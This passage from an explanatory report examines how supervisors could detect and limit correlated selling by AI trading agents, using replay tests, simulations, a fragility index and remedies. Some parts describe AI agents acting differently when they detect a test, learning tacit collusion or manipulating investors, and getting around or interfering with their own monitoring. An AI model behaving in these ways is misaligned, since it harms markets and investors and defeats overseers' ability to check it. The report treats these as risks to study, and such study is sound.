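An agent may also behave differently in a test. A model that detects an artificial scenario might be more careful than it is with real money, or follow instructions more literally. Comparing an exact replay with the logs can reveal this. If 26 of the 28 agents on the dominant model sold on the day but only 15 sell in the replay, something about the test has changed their behaviour. Another check is to run a copy of the agent on the live feed without the power to trade, so that its inputs look the same as the original's. Neither check works for invented events, because there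 is no real decision to compare with.

### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to run such experiments in a simulated market. Agents built on language models act as portfolio managers, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to limits, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated.

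The rule-based managers serve as a comparison group. If they make the same trades as the language models after a piece of news, the news is enough to explain those trades. If only the language models trade alike, including models from different companies, a shared assumption becomes more likely. According to BIS's poster, the project's aims include identifying what drives correlated behaviour, examining how stress amplifies it and exploring ways to change it.

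In a simulated market, unlike in a replay of separate decisions, each agent's trades can also change the prices that the others see. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report, but by early December 2026 the project was still under way and no results had appeared. Its findings will apply to real firms only as far as the simulated managers resemble them, and vendors' templates and firms' limits are usually confidential.

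### Agents that learn to coordinate

Agents might also learn to cooperate without communicating. This differs from reacting alike to news because each agent's behaviour depends on how the others respond to it. It also differs from ordinary herding because the agents may coordinate by trading less.

Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with colleagues, studied this in simulated markets. Their traders use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that traders with private information learned to react to it too weakly, and that all of them earned more than they would have in competition. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

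Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $120. If both buy heavily, the price quickly jumps to $120 and little profit remains. If both buy slowly, they can keep buying at low prices for longer, but each could gain by speeding up. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the slow pace can last:

- The traders learn to punish. If one buys too fast, the other trades aggressively for a while and wipes out the gain. This happens only when prices are not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage is not too large.
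- The traders have the same bias in how they learn. Each might give up on aggressive trading after a few bad results, for instance, without responding to the other at all. The survey calls this "artificial stupidity", and it can persist even in efficient markets.

Only punishment involves agents influencing one another, which is Manski's other explanation for similar behaviour. The learning bias is closer to a shared assumption, but it comes from the learning method rather than the training text.

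Researchers can separate the two by forcing one agent to break the pattern and watching how the others respond. They have mostly done this with programs that set prices for competing sellers. One test described in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cuts one seller's price to the competitive level and checks whether its rival retaliates. A rival that cuts its own price and later returns to its earlier high price has learned to punish. A supervisor could run this test in a simulation, but not by replaying one agent at a time, because an agent can only retaliate against another agent.

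The methods for measuring correlated behaviour could entirely miss coordination in which all the agents have learned to respond too weakly to news. The supervisor removes the agents' response to news before measuring the correlation, which removes the evidence of this coordination too. The supervisor would also have to check whether the agents respond more weakly than competing traders do.

It remains uncertain how likely such learning is in practice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two sellers whose programs could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the programs learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. An agent that decided once every six minutes of an eight-hour day would take two and a half years to reach 50,000 periods, while one that decided every second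 would take about 14 hours. Two sellers can also watch each other far more easily than forty fund managers can.

Most of this research concerns programs that learn continuously from their own results. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while a firm uses it, so an agent built on one can learn from its trades only through notes, stored memories or later training. But it may not need much practice, because it can reason about its rivals from the start. The survey also cites simulated auctions in which seller agents colluded more when they could communicate. In these auctions, the tendency to collude also varied with the model and its instructions.

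Dou and Goldstein have since turned to AI traders that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how such traders, when informed, could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude. To look for such coordination in logs, a supervisor would need a long record of the same agents trading against one another, including the times when one of them broke the pattern.

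## Which measurements warn of a market-wide fall

How heavily AI agents buy and sell as a group is probably a better warning of a market-wide fall than how many model providers they use. In a simulation by Kohli, an independent researcher, an index based on the agents' combined trades explained 56 per cent of the variation in later losses, while concentration among providers explained none. Concentration did matter when a single provider's model made a mistake. These results come from one simulated market, and the data to test them on real agents do not yet exist.

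Correlation alone is a poor warning because correlated agents can also steady a market. Volatility can also mislead. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, it rose as agents replaced random traders, even where the agents brought the price closer to its true value. In Kohli's simulation, agents managing 15 per cent of the market raised annual volatility only from 19.5 to 19.7 per cent but made sudden falls considerably worse.

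### Inside the simulated market

The market consists of shares in 20 large US companies. Kohli built its underlying price movements from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, drawn in blocks of about 20 days so that crashes and calm spells kept their shape. Each client has an agent that manages a portfolio of shares and cash. In the main version, the agents together hold 5 per cent of the market. Every day, each agent goes through four steps:

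1. It forms a view of each share's prospects. The view combines an opinion common to all providers' models, an interpretation specific to its own provider and a part specific to the client. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue.
2. If the client talks to it that day, it turns the view into new target holdings. Clients talk to their agents more after large market moves.
3. It checks its risk rules, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts their shareholdings when the market becomes more volatile. Three in ten have a loss limit, which halves the holdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak.
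4. It trades immediately to reach the new target.

The agents' combined trades then move each share's price according to a square-root law:

price effect = Y × σ × √(outstanding imbalance)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a constant for how strongly orders move prices, set here to 1. The outstanding imbalance is the agents' net buying or selling that the market has not yet absorbed, measured as a fraction of a normal day's trading. It fades by 5 per cent a day. If daily volatility is 1.2 per cent and agents sell 4 per cent of a normal day's volume, the price falls by 1.2 × √0.04, or 0.24 per cent, and selling four times as much would only double the fall.

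Kohli measures damage by how far the agents push down the share index over five days. The tail loss is the fall exceeded in only one five-day period in a hundred. It was 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when agents held 1 per cent of the market, 141 at 5 per cent and 216 at 15 per cent. The agents' tail losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

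A loss of 141 basis points (1.41 per cent) is smaller than the market's ordinary five-day swing of about 2.7 per cent, but it adds to whatever else is moving the market. The danger seems greatest in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed real crises with agents holding 10 per cent of the market, the 2020 crash deepened from 39.7 to about 48 per cent, but the long decline of 2008 became slightly shallower because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

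### Why five providers can act like two investors

Kohli took the providers' market shares from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The largest provider had 80.5 per cent, and the next four had 10.9, 5.9, 1.8 and 1.0 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to a concentration index of 0.66.

For a very large number of clients, the effective number of decision-makers is

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (r + (1 − r) × H)]

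H is the concentration index, and h is the client-specific share of the variation in agents' views. Kohli set h at 0.4. The rest of the variation comes from the models, and r is the share of that remainder common to all providers. The value of r, 0.48, is the residual correlation implied by the trading experiment of Ross and colleagues.

With these values, r + (1 − r) × H is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or 0.82. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.49, and 1 / 0.49 is about 2.0. If the clients were spread over countless small providers, H would be zero and the result would be 1 / (0.6 × 0.48), or about 3.5. Spreading the clients this widely would therefore add only about one and a half independent investors, because the models' opinions would still overlap a good deal.

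The figure of 2.0 is uncertain because chatbot use is a rough substitute for the money that agents manage with each model, and the client-specific share is an assumption. In other runs, Kohli varied that share from 0.2 to 0.9. The effective number would be 1.5 at a share of 0.2 and 12 at 0.9, so how far agents tailor their advice to each client could matter more than the number of providers.

### The fragility index

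The effective number describes how alike the agents' views are, but not how much damage their trades could do. For that, Kohli proposes a fragility index:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

- **s** is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily net trades, as a fraction of normal daily volume. A supervisor could calculate it from totals that firms supply through secure aggregation.
- **σ** is the daily volatility of the share index, which anyone can calculate from public prices.
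- **Y** is the same constant as in the price law. Brokers routinely estimate it from their trading records.
- **κ** is the loop gain, which measures how strongly selling feeds on itself. A supervisor would estimate how much agents sell on the day after a fall and how far such selling lowers prices, then multiply the two.

If a 1 per cent fall leads agents to sell enough to cause a further 0.2 per cent fall, κ is 0.2. Each further fall is a fifth of the one before, so the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 per cent. If κ reached 1, each fall would be as large as the one before, and the selling would not stop on its own.

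Suppose the agents' combined trades have a standard deviation of 4 per cent of daily volume, volatility is 1.2 per cent and Y is 1. Without feedback, the index is 10,000 × 0.012 × √0.04, or 24. With a loop gain of 0.2, it rises to 30. The factor of 10,000 puts the index in basis points, but a supervisor would still need past data to convert it into a forecast of the tail loss.

To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings and ran each for five years. Kohli calculated each measure from the first half of a run and used it to forecast the tail loss in the second half. Kohli fitted the forecasts on 160 of the markets and checked them on the other 80.

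| Measure | Variation in later tail losses explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 56% |
| Volatility of the agents' combined trades (s) | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation of agents' trades | 1% |
| Concentration index for providers | −1% |

A negative figure means the forecasts were slightly worse than guessing the average. The 12 per cent for the correlation of views would also mislead a supervisor, because markets where agents had more similar views tended to have smaller losses.

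The 1 per cent figure for the correlation of trades matters most to a supervisor who has used the agents' logs to measure how closely the agents act together. Correlation does not depend on how much the agents trade, so forty small funds could make perfectly correlated trades without moving the market, while large funds with a modest correlation could move it a great deal. A supervisor therefore needs to know both how much the agents trade and how similar their trades are.

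Even the best forecasts were rough, with an average error of 39 basis points when the typical tail loss was 87. The test also favours the index, because prices in all 240 markets follow the same kind of square-root law that the index contains. Kohli let the agents' share of the market vary thirtyfold, which helps any measure that reflects the size of their trades. Concentration also varied widely, with between two and ten providers of very unequal sizes, so a narrow range does not explain its failure as a predictor.

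### Why selling rules matter more than similar views

In the simulation, similar views mostly move money between shares. If every agent comes to prefer one company to another, they all buy the first and sell the second, which may move both prices a long way but barely changes the index. When Kohli made the agents act more forcefully on their views, the largest shifts between shares grew from 327 to 445 basis points, while the tail loss for the whole index fell slightly, from 195 to 186.

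A volatility target makes an agent sell part of every shareholding at once. Under Kohli's settings, a client with €100,000, of which €60,000 is normally in shares, has an annual volatility limit of 12 per cent. If the market's volatility rises to 30 per cent, the portfolio's rises to about 18 per cent, so the agent cuts the shareholding by a third, selling €20,000 of shares across all 20 companies. A bolder client with €90,000 in shares has a limit of 18 per cent and a portfolio volatility of 27 per cent, so that client's agent also sells a third.

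The two agents sell at the same time because the main version sets every client's limit in proportion to that client's normal shareholding. All the volatility targets therefore start to take effect when the market's volatility passes about 20 per cent. This is close to ordinary conditions, since the real shares behind the simulation had an average volatility of 18.9 per cent. Kohli thus partly assumed the synchronised selling that the simulation produced. Real firms may choose more varied limits, and a supervisor could find out by asking them.

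### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Selling rules of this kind helped to cause a crash long before there were language models. Portfolio insurance was a formula that limited a fund's losses by selling shares as the market fell. Suppose a fund has €100 million and must not fall below €80 million. Under the formula, it holds three times the difference, €60 million, in shares. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth €54 million and the fund €94 million. The difference is now €14 million, so the fund should hold only €42 million in shares, and it sells €12 million. The sale lowers prices a little further, which makes every fund with such a formula sell again.

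Kohli recounts that by October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion in this way, and a few of them did a large share of the selling. On 19 October, US shares lost more than a fifth of their value. The formula cannot fully explain the drop, because prices also fell sharply in countries where few investors used it.

For a supervisor in 1987, the most useful figure would have been the total that the funds' formulas would sell after a fall of, say, 10 per cent. Counting how many independent opinions the funds' managers held would have been of little use. The fragility index is meant to capture something similar to the sales figure, using the agents' combined trades and their reaction to falling prices.

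The parallel with 1987 is limited. The main sellers then were a few large institutions that supervisors could have questioned within a day, whereas agents might serve millions of small clients. Stock exchanges also had no market-wide circuit breaker, while the simulation includes today's US rule, which first pauses trading when the index falls 7 per cent in a day.

### When one provider makes a mistake

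Concentration matters much more when one provider's model is wrong about the whole market. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as they might be after misreading the news or receiving corrupted data, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the error.

| Provider with the error | Share of agents | Largest fall caused |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant provider of consumer chatbots | 80% | 105 basis points |
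| Largest provider to businesses | 40% | 67 basis points |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 19 basis points |

When the same error affected every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference to the size of the fall. The fall was 122 basis points when providers had the market shares of the consumer chatbots, and 128 when there were ten equal providers. A supervisor can therefore use the concentration index to judge how far one provider's mistake could spread, but not to judge the danger from an assumption that all the models share.

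Spreading agents over more providers makes each mistake smaller, but may make mistakes more frequent. If every provider had the same chance of an error, ten equal providers would have ten times as many errors as one. Ten falls of 19 basis points total 190, which is more than a single fall of 105. Markets usually absorb ten small falls at different times more easily than one large fall, so diversity still helps, though less than the table suggests.

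Insurance has a similar problem. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that a shared model could misjudge one type of building in several insurers' portfolios at once, even if the insurers buy from different vendors. If a correction to the model raised its estimate of flood risk in one region, several insurers might also cut their cover there at the same time. Others might not, because their portfolios and other calculations differ.

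### How much depends on the assumptions

The square-root law explains the odd finding that similar views slightly reduced market-wide losses. Under this law, further selling moves prices less when trading is already out of balance. Suppose agents have been buying share A and selling share B, leaving imbalances of +4 and −4 units. In arbitrary units, this raises A's price by √4 = 2 and lowers B's by 2. The risk rules then make agents sell one unit of each. A's price effect drops from 2 to √3 (1.73) and B's from −2 to −√5 (−2.24), so the average price falls by about 0.25. Without the earlier trades, each price would have fallen by 1.

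If price effects were proportional to the imbalance, the average fall would be 1 in both cases. Kohli repeated the comparison with proportional price effects, using agents that acted forcefully on their views. The estimated effect of concentration on losses moved from −0.34 to −0.10, but each estimate has an uncertainty of 0.17, so the change could be due to chance. Concentration still did not increase market-wide losses, which suggests that this result does not depend on the square-root law.

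The price law matters more for the feedback from selling. When price effects were proportional and every agent had risk rules, raising the agents' share of the market from 5 to 20 per cent increased the tail loss from 308 to 1,052 basis points. In separate runs that kept the square-root law, Kohli let other traders withdraw strongly in a crisis, and the price movements that agents caused grew without limit in one of three simulated markets. The loop gain added nothing to the forecasts in the main test, but it could become the most important part of the index in a market where price movements grow this way.

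The result about similar views relies on a different assumption, that agents mostly compare one share with another. The forty bond managers' agents instead read a central bank statement as bad news for long bonds in general, and thirty-three of them sold without a risk rule requiring it. Their case is closer to the single-provider experiment than to the main simulation. The simulation also covers only large companies' shares, and Kohli warns that prices react more strongly in less liquid markets.

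### Research that points the other way

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, put more weight on shared models. They prove that the risk from a common failure does not disappear as the number of agents grows. In their main example, each agent loses 0.15 on average from its own mistakes. The shared model has a 3 per cent chance of failing, which adds 1 to every agent's loss, so the overall average loss is 0.18. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the shared model fails three times out of five, so the average loss across a very large group is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. If the shared failure could not happen, it would be 0.15.

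The proof is sound, but it assumes that the shared model fails and harms everyone. It does not show how often that happens, and the numbers are illustrative. It is consistent with Kohli's single-provider experiment, which has the same kind of failure. The disagreement is about what a supervisor should watch. Nagaraj and Lee include the concentration of shared models, prompts and tools among the quantities for forecasting losses, but in Kohli's test the concentration of providers had no forecasting value.

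A second result by Nagaraj and Lee is closer to Kohli's view. They show that agents can share a risk even if each runs on a different model, provided that they respond to one another more strongly under stress. In their example, each agent's loss grows by 10 per cent of its peers' average loss in calm conditions and by 60 per cent of it in a crisis. If the agents' own losses average 0.15 before this effect, the average loss rises from 0.17 (0.15 / 0.9) in calm conditions to 0.38 (0.15 / 0.4) in a crisis. A concentration index close to zero would give no warning of this. Nobody has tested whether real agents respond to their peers more strongly under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating Hansen and Lee's herding experiment with less time to decide or with conflicting signals.

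The stress simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw adds little evidence on whether shared models or selling rules do more harm. They tuned it to make the chance of a joint loss rise from 39.2 to 79.3 per cent under stress. The correlation between the two agents' returns rises from 0.21 to 0.81, but each agent's own chance of a loss also rises, from 60 to 85 per cent. Even if the agents were independent, the chance of a joint loss would rise from 36 per cent (0.6²) to 72 per cent (0.85²), so most of the increase comes from the assumption that each agent loses more often. The simulation also has no providers and no effect of trades on prices, and it would need both to compare shared models with selling rules.

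Aldridge and Krawciw also see a sign of crowding in real returns. They looked at a trading strategy that used language models to interpret news. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after such models became widely available in 2018. But the returns would also have fallen if more traders had made prices reflect the news faster, which would be good for the market.

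### Data that would settle the question

Logs from the market's worst days would be the most direct evidence. For each sale, a supervisor would need to know the amount, the model version and whether a risk rule or a new answer from the model triggered it. If Kohli is right, the logs would show that rules triggered most of the net selling, and that agents with similar rules sold together whichever model they used. If shared models are the greater danger, the logs would show that most sales followed a model's answer and clustered by model version.

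The logs should also include each rule's settings and who chose them. Kohli treats models and rules as separate, but a vendor might ask a language model to suggest a loss limit. If models from several companies all suggested 15 per cent, the rules would be synchronised because the models shared an assumption.

A supervisor could test other parts of the simulation with two further sets of records. Records of faulty updates at large and small providers could show whether the effect on prices grows with the amount of money each provider's models manage. Brokers' trade records could show whether prices follow a square-root law or fall in proportion to the selling when many agents sell together in a crisis.

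Comparing the measures directly would take longer. A year contains only about fifty separate five-day periods, so a fall that happens in one period out of a hundred comes about once every two years. Supervisors would have to pool data from many markets and countries to get close to the 240 cases in the simulation. They would also have to estimate how much of each fall the agents caused, because real prices show only the total fall.

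## What supervisors can do with a warning, and what watching cannot do

A warning from agents' audit logs would usually come too late for a person to stop correlated selling. In the forty managers' case, the agents would have placed all their orders before an official could telephone the first firm. Logs are more useful beforehand, for designing limits and stress tests, and afterwards, for finding the cause. Other measures reduce the damage without detecting anything. In Kohli's simulation, three measures together cut the worst market-wide losses by 63 per cent, while spreading clients over more model providers made no measurable difference.

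### How far the selling gets before anyone can act

Suppose the forty bond managers' software sends the supervisor a running total of their agents' sell orders every minute, which no supervisor collects today. Nine agents have placed their €60 million orders by 14:02, twenty-one by 14:03 and all thirty-three by 14:05. The supervisor's software raises an alarm once the total passes €500 million, roughly what dealers can absorb in six minutes.

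| Time | What happens | Orders placed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:04 | The central bank's statement reaches the agents | None |
| 14:02:10 | The supervisor's software receives the 14:02 total and raises an alarm | €0.7 billion |
| 14:02:20 | An automatic limit, if there is one, blocks further orders from agents | €0.8 billion |
| 14:05 | An official has ruled out a data error and calls a senior colleague | €2.0 billion |
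| 14:15 | The supervisor asks trading venues to suspend trading in the bond | €2.0 billion |
| 15:00 | Staff have spoken to most of the managers | €2.0 billion |
| Next morning | Firms' answers show that 26 of the 33 sellers used the same provider's model | €2.0 billion |
| Some weeks later | Replay tests suggest why the agents sold | €2.0 billion |

The automatic limit would block twenty orders worth €1.2 billion, while the human steps would block none, even though the table assumes that officials work quickly. Officials cannot skip the check for a data error, because most alarms from such short windows are false.

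Each step also needs someone with the power to take it. A manager can switch off its own agent, a venue can pause trading, and in the EU a securities regulator can order a suspension. Managers could still sell directly to dealers if the venues paused trading. Only the central bank can buy bonds on a large scale, and it normally deliberates first. In September 2022, the UK government announced plans for tax cuts, which set off a fall in government bond prices that forced pension funds to sell. The Bank of England began buying bonds five days after the announcement.

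*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise a concern with the firms first and then speak to regulators. That order suits a risk that builds up over months, but it would not help much in a fast sell-off.

Agents that move bank deposits could leave supervisors even less time. In a June 2026 interview with Banking Dive, the US congressman Bill Foster imagined customers whose agents had standing orders to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. He thinks such agents could have made Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, collapse in seconds instead of hours. He argues that only the Federal Reserve can stop such a run, by lending to the bank, and that it cannot do so on the basis of a three-month-old report. Foster wants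 regulators to see in real time which assets a bank could pledge for a loan, but records of the customers' agents would not show this.

### What observation is good for

Observation is useful even if supervisors cannot react within minutes. After the Flash Crash, US regulators needed almost five months to publish their account. With logs that can be compared across firms, a supervisor could know by the next morning which model versions, templates and data feeds the sellers shared. The firms would still depend on those shared components, so the supervisor would have time to act before the next central bank statement.

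Logs would also make stress tests more realistic. Anyone stress-testing the bond market has to assume how many agents would sell after a given piece of news. Records of past decisions, including decisions to do nothing, would replace part of that guess with evidence. Kohli had to assume how much agents tailor their views to each client and how similar their risk rules are, and logs could supply both figures.

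An automatic limit on agents' combined trading also requires monitoring across firms, because no single firm can see the total. Enforcing the limit takes only that total, which firms can supply through secure aggregation.

Finally, records may deter careless design. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reports a 2024 speech in which Hall warned that heads of trading would be responsible if AI strategies went wrong. The warning is more credible if a log shows who set an agent's limits and who approved its sales. But it does little to deter correlated behaviour, because each of the thirty-three sales was reasonable on its own. Business Quarter reports the Financial Policy Committee's view that autonomous systems could strain markets even if each one did what its owner intended.

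Monitoring can even discourage firms from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that detailed records give a regulator more evidence to use against a firm and prevent the firm from pleading ignorance. A legal duty to keep logs would stop firms from recording less, but it would not make them study the logs.

### Danielsson and Uthemann: a race the authorities are losing

Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada are more pessimistic (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). They argue that banks that use AI gain an immediate advantage, so their competitors have to follow. Supervisors have less money than the banks and compete with them for the same scarce experts. They expect supervisors to fall further behind, and think the authorities can do little or nothing to slow the spread of autonomous systems.

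They argue that AI will also make crises faster. In a shock, a bank has to choose between staying in the market and running, which means selling assets and withdrawing funding. If others are about to run, the first to leave gets the best price and the last may fail. AI systems can monitor one another's trades for signs of a run and treat each sale as confirmation. A crisis that once lasted days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. On calm days the same systems would smooth out small price movements, so low volatility would not mean that the risk of a crisis was low.

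The usual penalties are also less effective. A supervisor influences a bank by threatening fines or the loss of bonuses, but these threats have no direct effect on an algorithm. The bank has to control the AI, and it often cannot explain the AI's decisions.

Danielsson and Uthemann still want supervisors to observe more. They recommend tracking which AI systems each part of a bank uses and where it obtained them. They also want supervisors to run their own AI and connect it directly to firms' systems, for example to ask how a bank's AI would respond to a given shock. *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides by Danielsson from December 2025, adds major model updates and similar risk moves across firms to the list.

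Their account of fast crises is theoretical, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Hansen and Lee's agents mostly ignored the crowd, but Anand and colleagues' simulated investors could all have run at once if the news had been bad enough.

### Reed and colleagues: real-time oversight

Reed and colleagues, lawyers at Queen Mary University of London whose research Microsoft funded, reach a similar conclusion by looking at regulation. Most oversight relies on what a firm reports about past events. They argue that this kind of oversight no longer manages the risk, because an autonomous agent's next action may not resemble its last, and nobody can reliably explain either.

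They propose that reviewers have real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation. Reviewers would also need a clear way to escalate problems and possibly the authority to suspend an agent. Because people could not read that much material, AI would have to do most of the supervision. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in 2026, recommended that the regulator develop such a system and use it to look for risks that firms share.

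They also want regulation to cover the whole supply chain. They doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine the information this would produce, and suggest requiring the large AI providers to analyse it. Those providers' own models might be causing the correlated behaviour, so a supervisor would need a way to check their analysis.

Until better measures exist, they would judge an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would. That standard works for a single firm's mistakes but not for the forty managers, because all thirty-three agents could pass while their combined sales damaged the market.

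In 1987, funds with portfolio insurance sold together because they used the same kind of formula, so the paper's premise that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional is too strong. So is its premise that an AI's response cannot be reproduced and that one breach therefore reveals little about the next. A single answer may be hard to reproduce, but a supervisor can estimate how often an agent would sell by replaying the decision many times.

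### A model provider in another country

A supervisor may have no authority over the company that trained the model, and Reed and colleagues warn that a foreign government may object if the supervisor seeks that authority. Several countries could also impose contradictory rules on the same provider.

Supervisors can best respond by working through the firms. FCA rules already require a firm that outsources an important function to ensure that its supplier cooperates with the regulator, gives access to relevant data and discloses developments that may affect the service. Cloud companies responded to such rules by offering special contracts for financial firms. Model providers may resist promising how an agent will behave, but they can more easily promise notice of a new version. If the provider refuses, the supervisor can still restrict what the firm lets its agent do.

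### Firms and agents that adapt to the measurement

Once firms know what triggers an alarm, some will adjust their behaviour. A manager could split a €60 million sale across several time windows, or ask a vendor to rename a shared model. Agents may also sell early, before a limit takes effect. In a 1994 theoretical model, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that a circuit breaker can increase price swings by leading traders to trade earlier.

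When firms change their behaviour to avoid an alarm, the effect depends on what the alarm measures. If managers spread their sales over several hours, the market is safer, as the supervisor wanted, but renaming a model does not reduce the risk. A supervisor should therefore base limits on orders, which venues and dealers also record, and use model names only to investigate causes. It can also keep the exact timing of its checks secret.

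Agents that interfere with their own monitoring are harder to deal with. Reed and colleagues warn that training an agent by rewarding it for reaching a goal may also teach it to get around controls. It helps to keep the recorder separate from the agent and to compare the log with outside records.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A supervisor's AI may make the same mistakes as the models it monitors. Danielsson adds that AI has little data on crises, since they are rare and differ in their details. It is therefore least reliable during a crisis, when a supervisor most needs it.

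But a simple count of sell orders, which needs no language model, would have triggered the alarm at 14:02 however the agents interpreted the statement. Supervisors can keep the alarm simple and use AI to search for explanations. They can also test the AI by adding invented cases of correlated selling to a copy of the data and measuring how many it finds.

### Warnings that cause the run

A public warning that agents are selling bonds gives every other agent a reason to sell. Even a private warning is risky, because a manager who hears that thirty-two others may be about to sell has an incentive to sell first. The first step Hall described, contacting the firms, carries this risk.

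A supervisor can reduce this danger by telling each firm only what it should change. For example, it could ask a manager to move a loss limit without revealing how many others share it. Publishing general statistics regularly and after a delay would also make any single release less alarming. In an emergency, the supervisor could announce a warning together with a remedy, such as central bank lending. An automatic limit also acts as a signal, because agents can notice when it takes effect.

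### Why each firm still buys the best model

Better information does not remove a firm's reason to use the same model as everyone else. Suppose the best model earns each of forty managers an extra €200,000 a year, but each adoption raises every manager's expected loss by €10,000 a year because a joint sale becomes more damaging. A manager that switches gains €190,000 a year after its own share of the damage, and adds a total of €390,000 to the expected losses of the other thirty-nine. If all forty switch, each earns an extra €200,000 a year, but its expected loss rises by €400,000.

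Every manager could know these figures and still switch. A supervisor would have to change the incentive, perhaps by requiring more capital from firms that depend on a very common model. It would need good measurements to set that charge fairly. If Kohli is right, the supervisor may do better to change something firms care less about, such as the exact settings of their risk rules.

### Remedies in Kohli's simulation

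Kohli tested remedies in the main version of the simulated market. Each run with a remedy used the same clients, opinions and underlying price movements as the run without it. The table shows how much each remedy changed the tail loss.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% |
| Advice tailored much more closely to each client | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
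| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' combined trades on busy days | −35% |
| Varying the settings of risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The limit took effect when agents' trades passed 20 per cent of normal daily volume, and then held them to 10 per cent. It applied on 14.6 per cent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 per cent, or about two days a year, when the other two measures were also in place. The three measures together would reduce a tail loss of 141 basis points to about 52, with no measurable cost to clients.

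The best remedy depends on the kind of rule. In markets where every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65 per cent, while slower trading cut it by only 19 per cent. The volatility that triggers these rules mostly comes from the wider market, so selling more slowly does not stop them from being triggered. Where every agent had a loss limit, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34 per cent. Varying the settings had no clear effect there, because clients with different portfolios already reach their loss limits at different times.

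The combination also reduced the fall from 122 to 64 basis points when a false piece of bad news misled all the providers' models. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the combination reduced the extra fall they caused from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli changed the simulation's assumptions in 14 ways, for example by making price effects proportional to trades, and the reduction stayed between 59 and 70 per cent, close to the original 63 per cent. But the simulated volatility targets all have the same trigger point, so varying the settings would achieve less among real firms whose settings already differ. The simulation also has no traders who notice a slow sale and sell ahead of it.

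If the forty managers spread their sales over five days, they would sell about €400 million a day, less than dealers could absorb in six minutes. But no manager who expected prices to fall would choose to wait while the others sold, so a rule would have to bind them all. The rule would also stop managers from acting quickly on news that really was bad.

### Circuit breakers and central bank triggers

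Circuit breakers need only price data to work. Kohli considers them necessary but late, since they act only after a large fall. They also cannot distinguish a faulty model from bad news. However, a pause gives people time, usually fifteen minutes under the US rule. If a breaker stopped the bond market at 14:03, the supervisor could ask firms which model versions were selling and have the answers before trading resumed.

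Breeden has suggested considering market-wide kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a crash. Danielsson doubts that authorities could simply turn AI off, because firms may depend on it for other work and a shutdown could cause more disruption. Switching off every agent would also remove those that would otherwise buy during the crash.

Danielsson and Uthemann prefer a central bank facility that starts automatically. Suppose a bond has fallen to 97, and an agent expects it either to recover to 100 or, if everyone sells, to drop to 80. Selling now avoids a loss of 17 if everyone sells, but gives up a gain of 3 if the price recovers. It therefore pays to sell if the chance of a general sell-off is above 15 per cent (3/20). If the central bank has promised to buy at 92, selling avoids a loss of only 5, and the threshold rises to 37.5 per cent (3/8). Fewer agents would sell, and the central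 bank might never have to buy.

The promise has to leave investors with some of the risk. If the central bank promised to buy at 96, an agent could borrow heavily to buy bonds at 97, because it could lose at most 1 on each. Central banks usually prefer to keep their intentions vague for this reason.

### Fallback models and staggered updates

An agent can switch to a second model if its first one fails, though many firms may pick the same backup. A backup does not help when the first model gives a confident wrong answer, unless the firm notices and switches. Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to take over one another's basic functions, as she says firms can under Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. Her concern is cyberattacks, but separate systems would also help in an ordinary outage.

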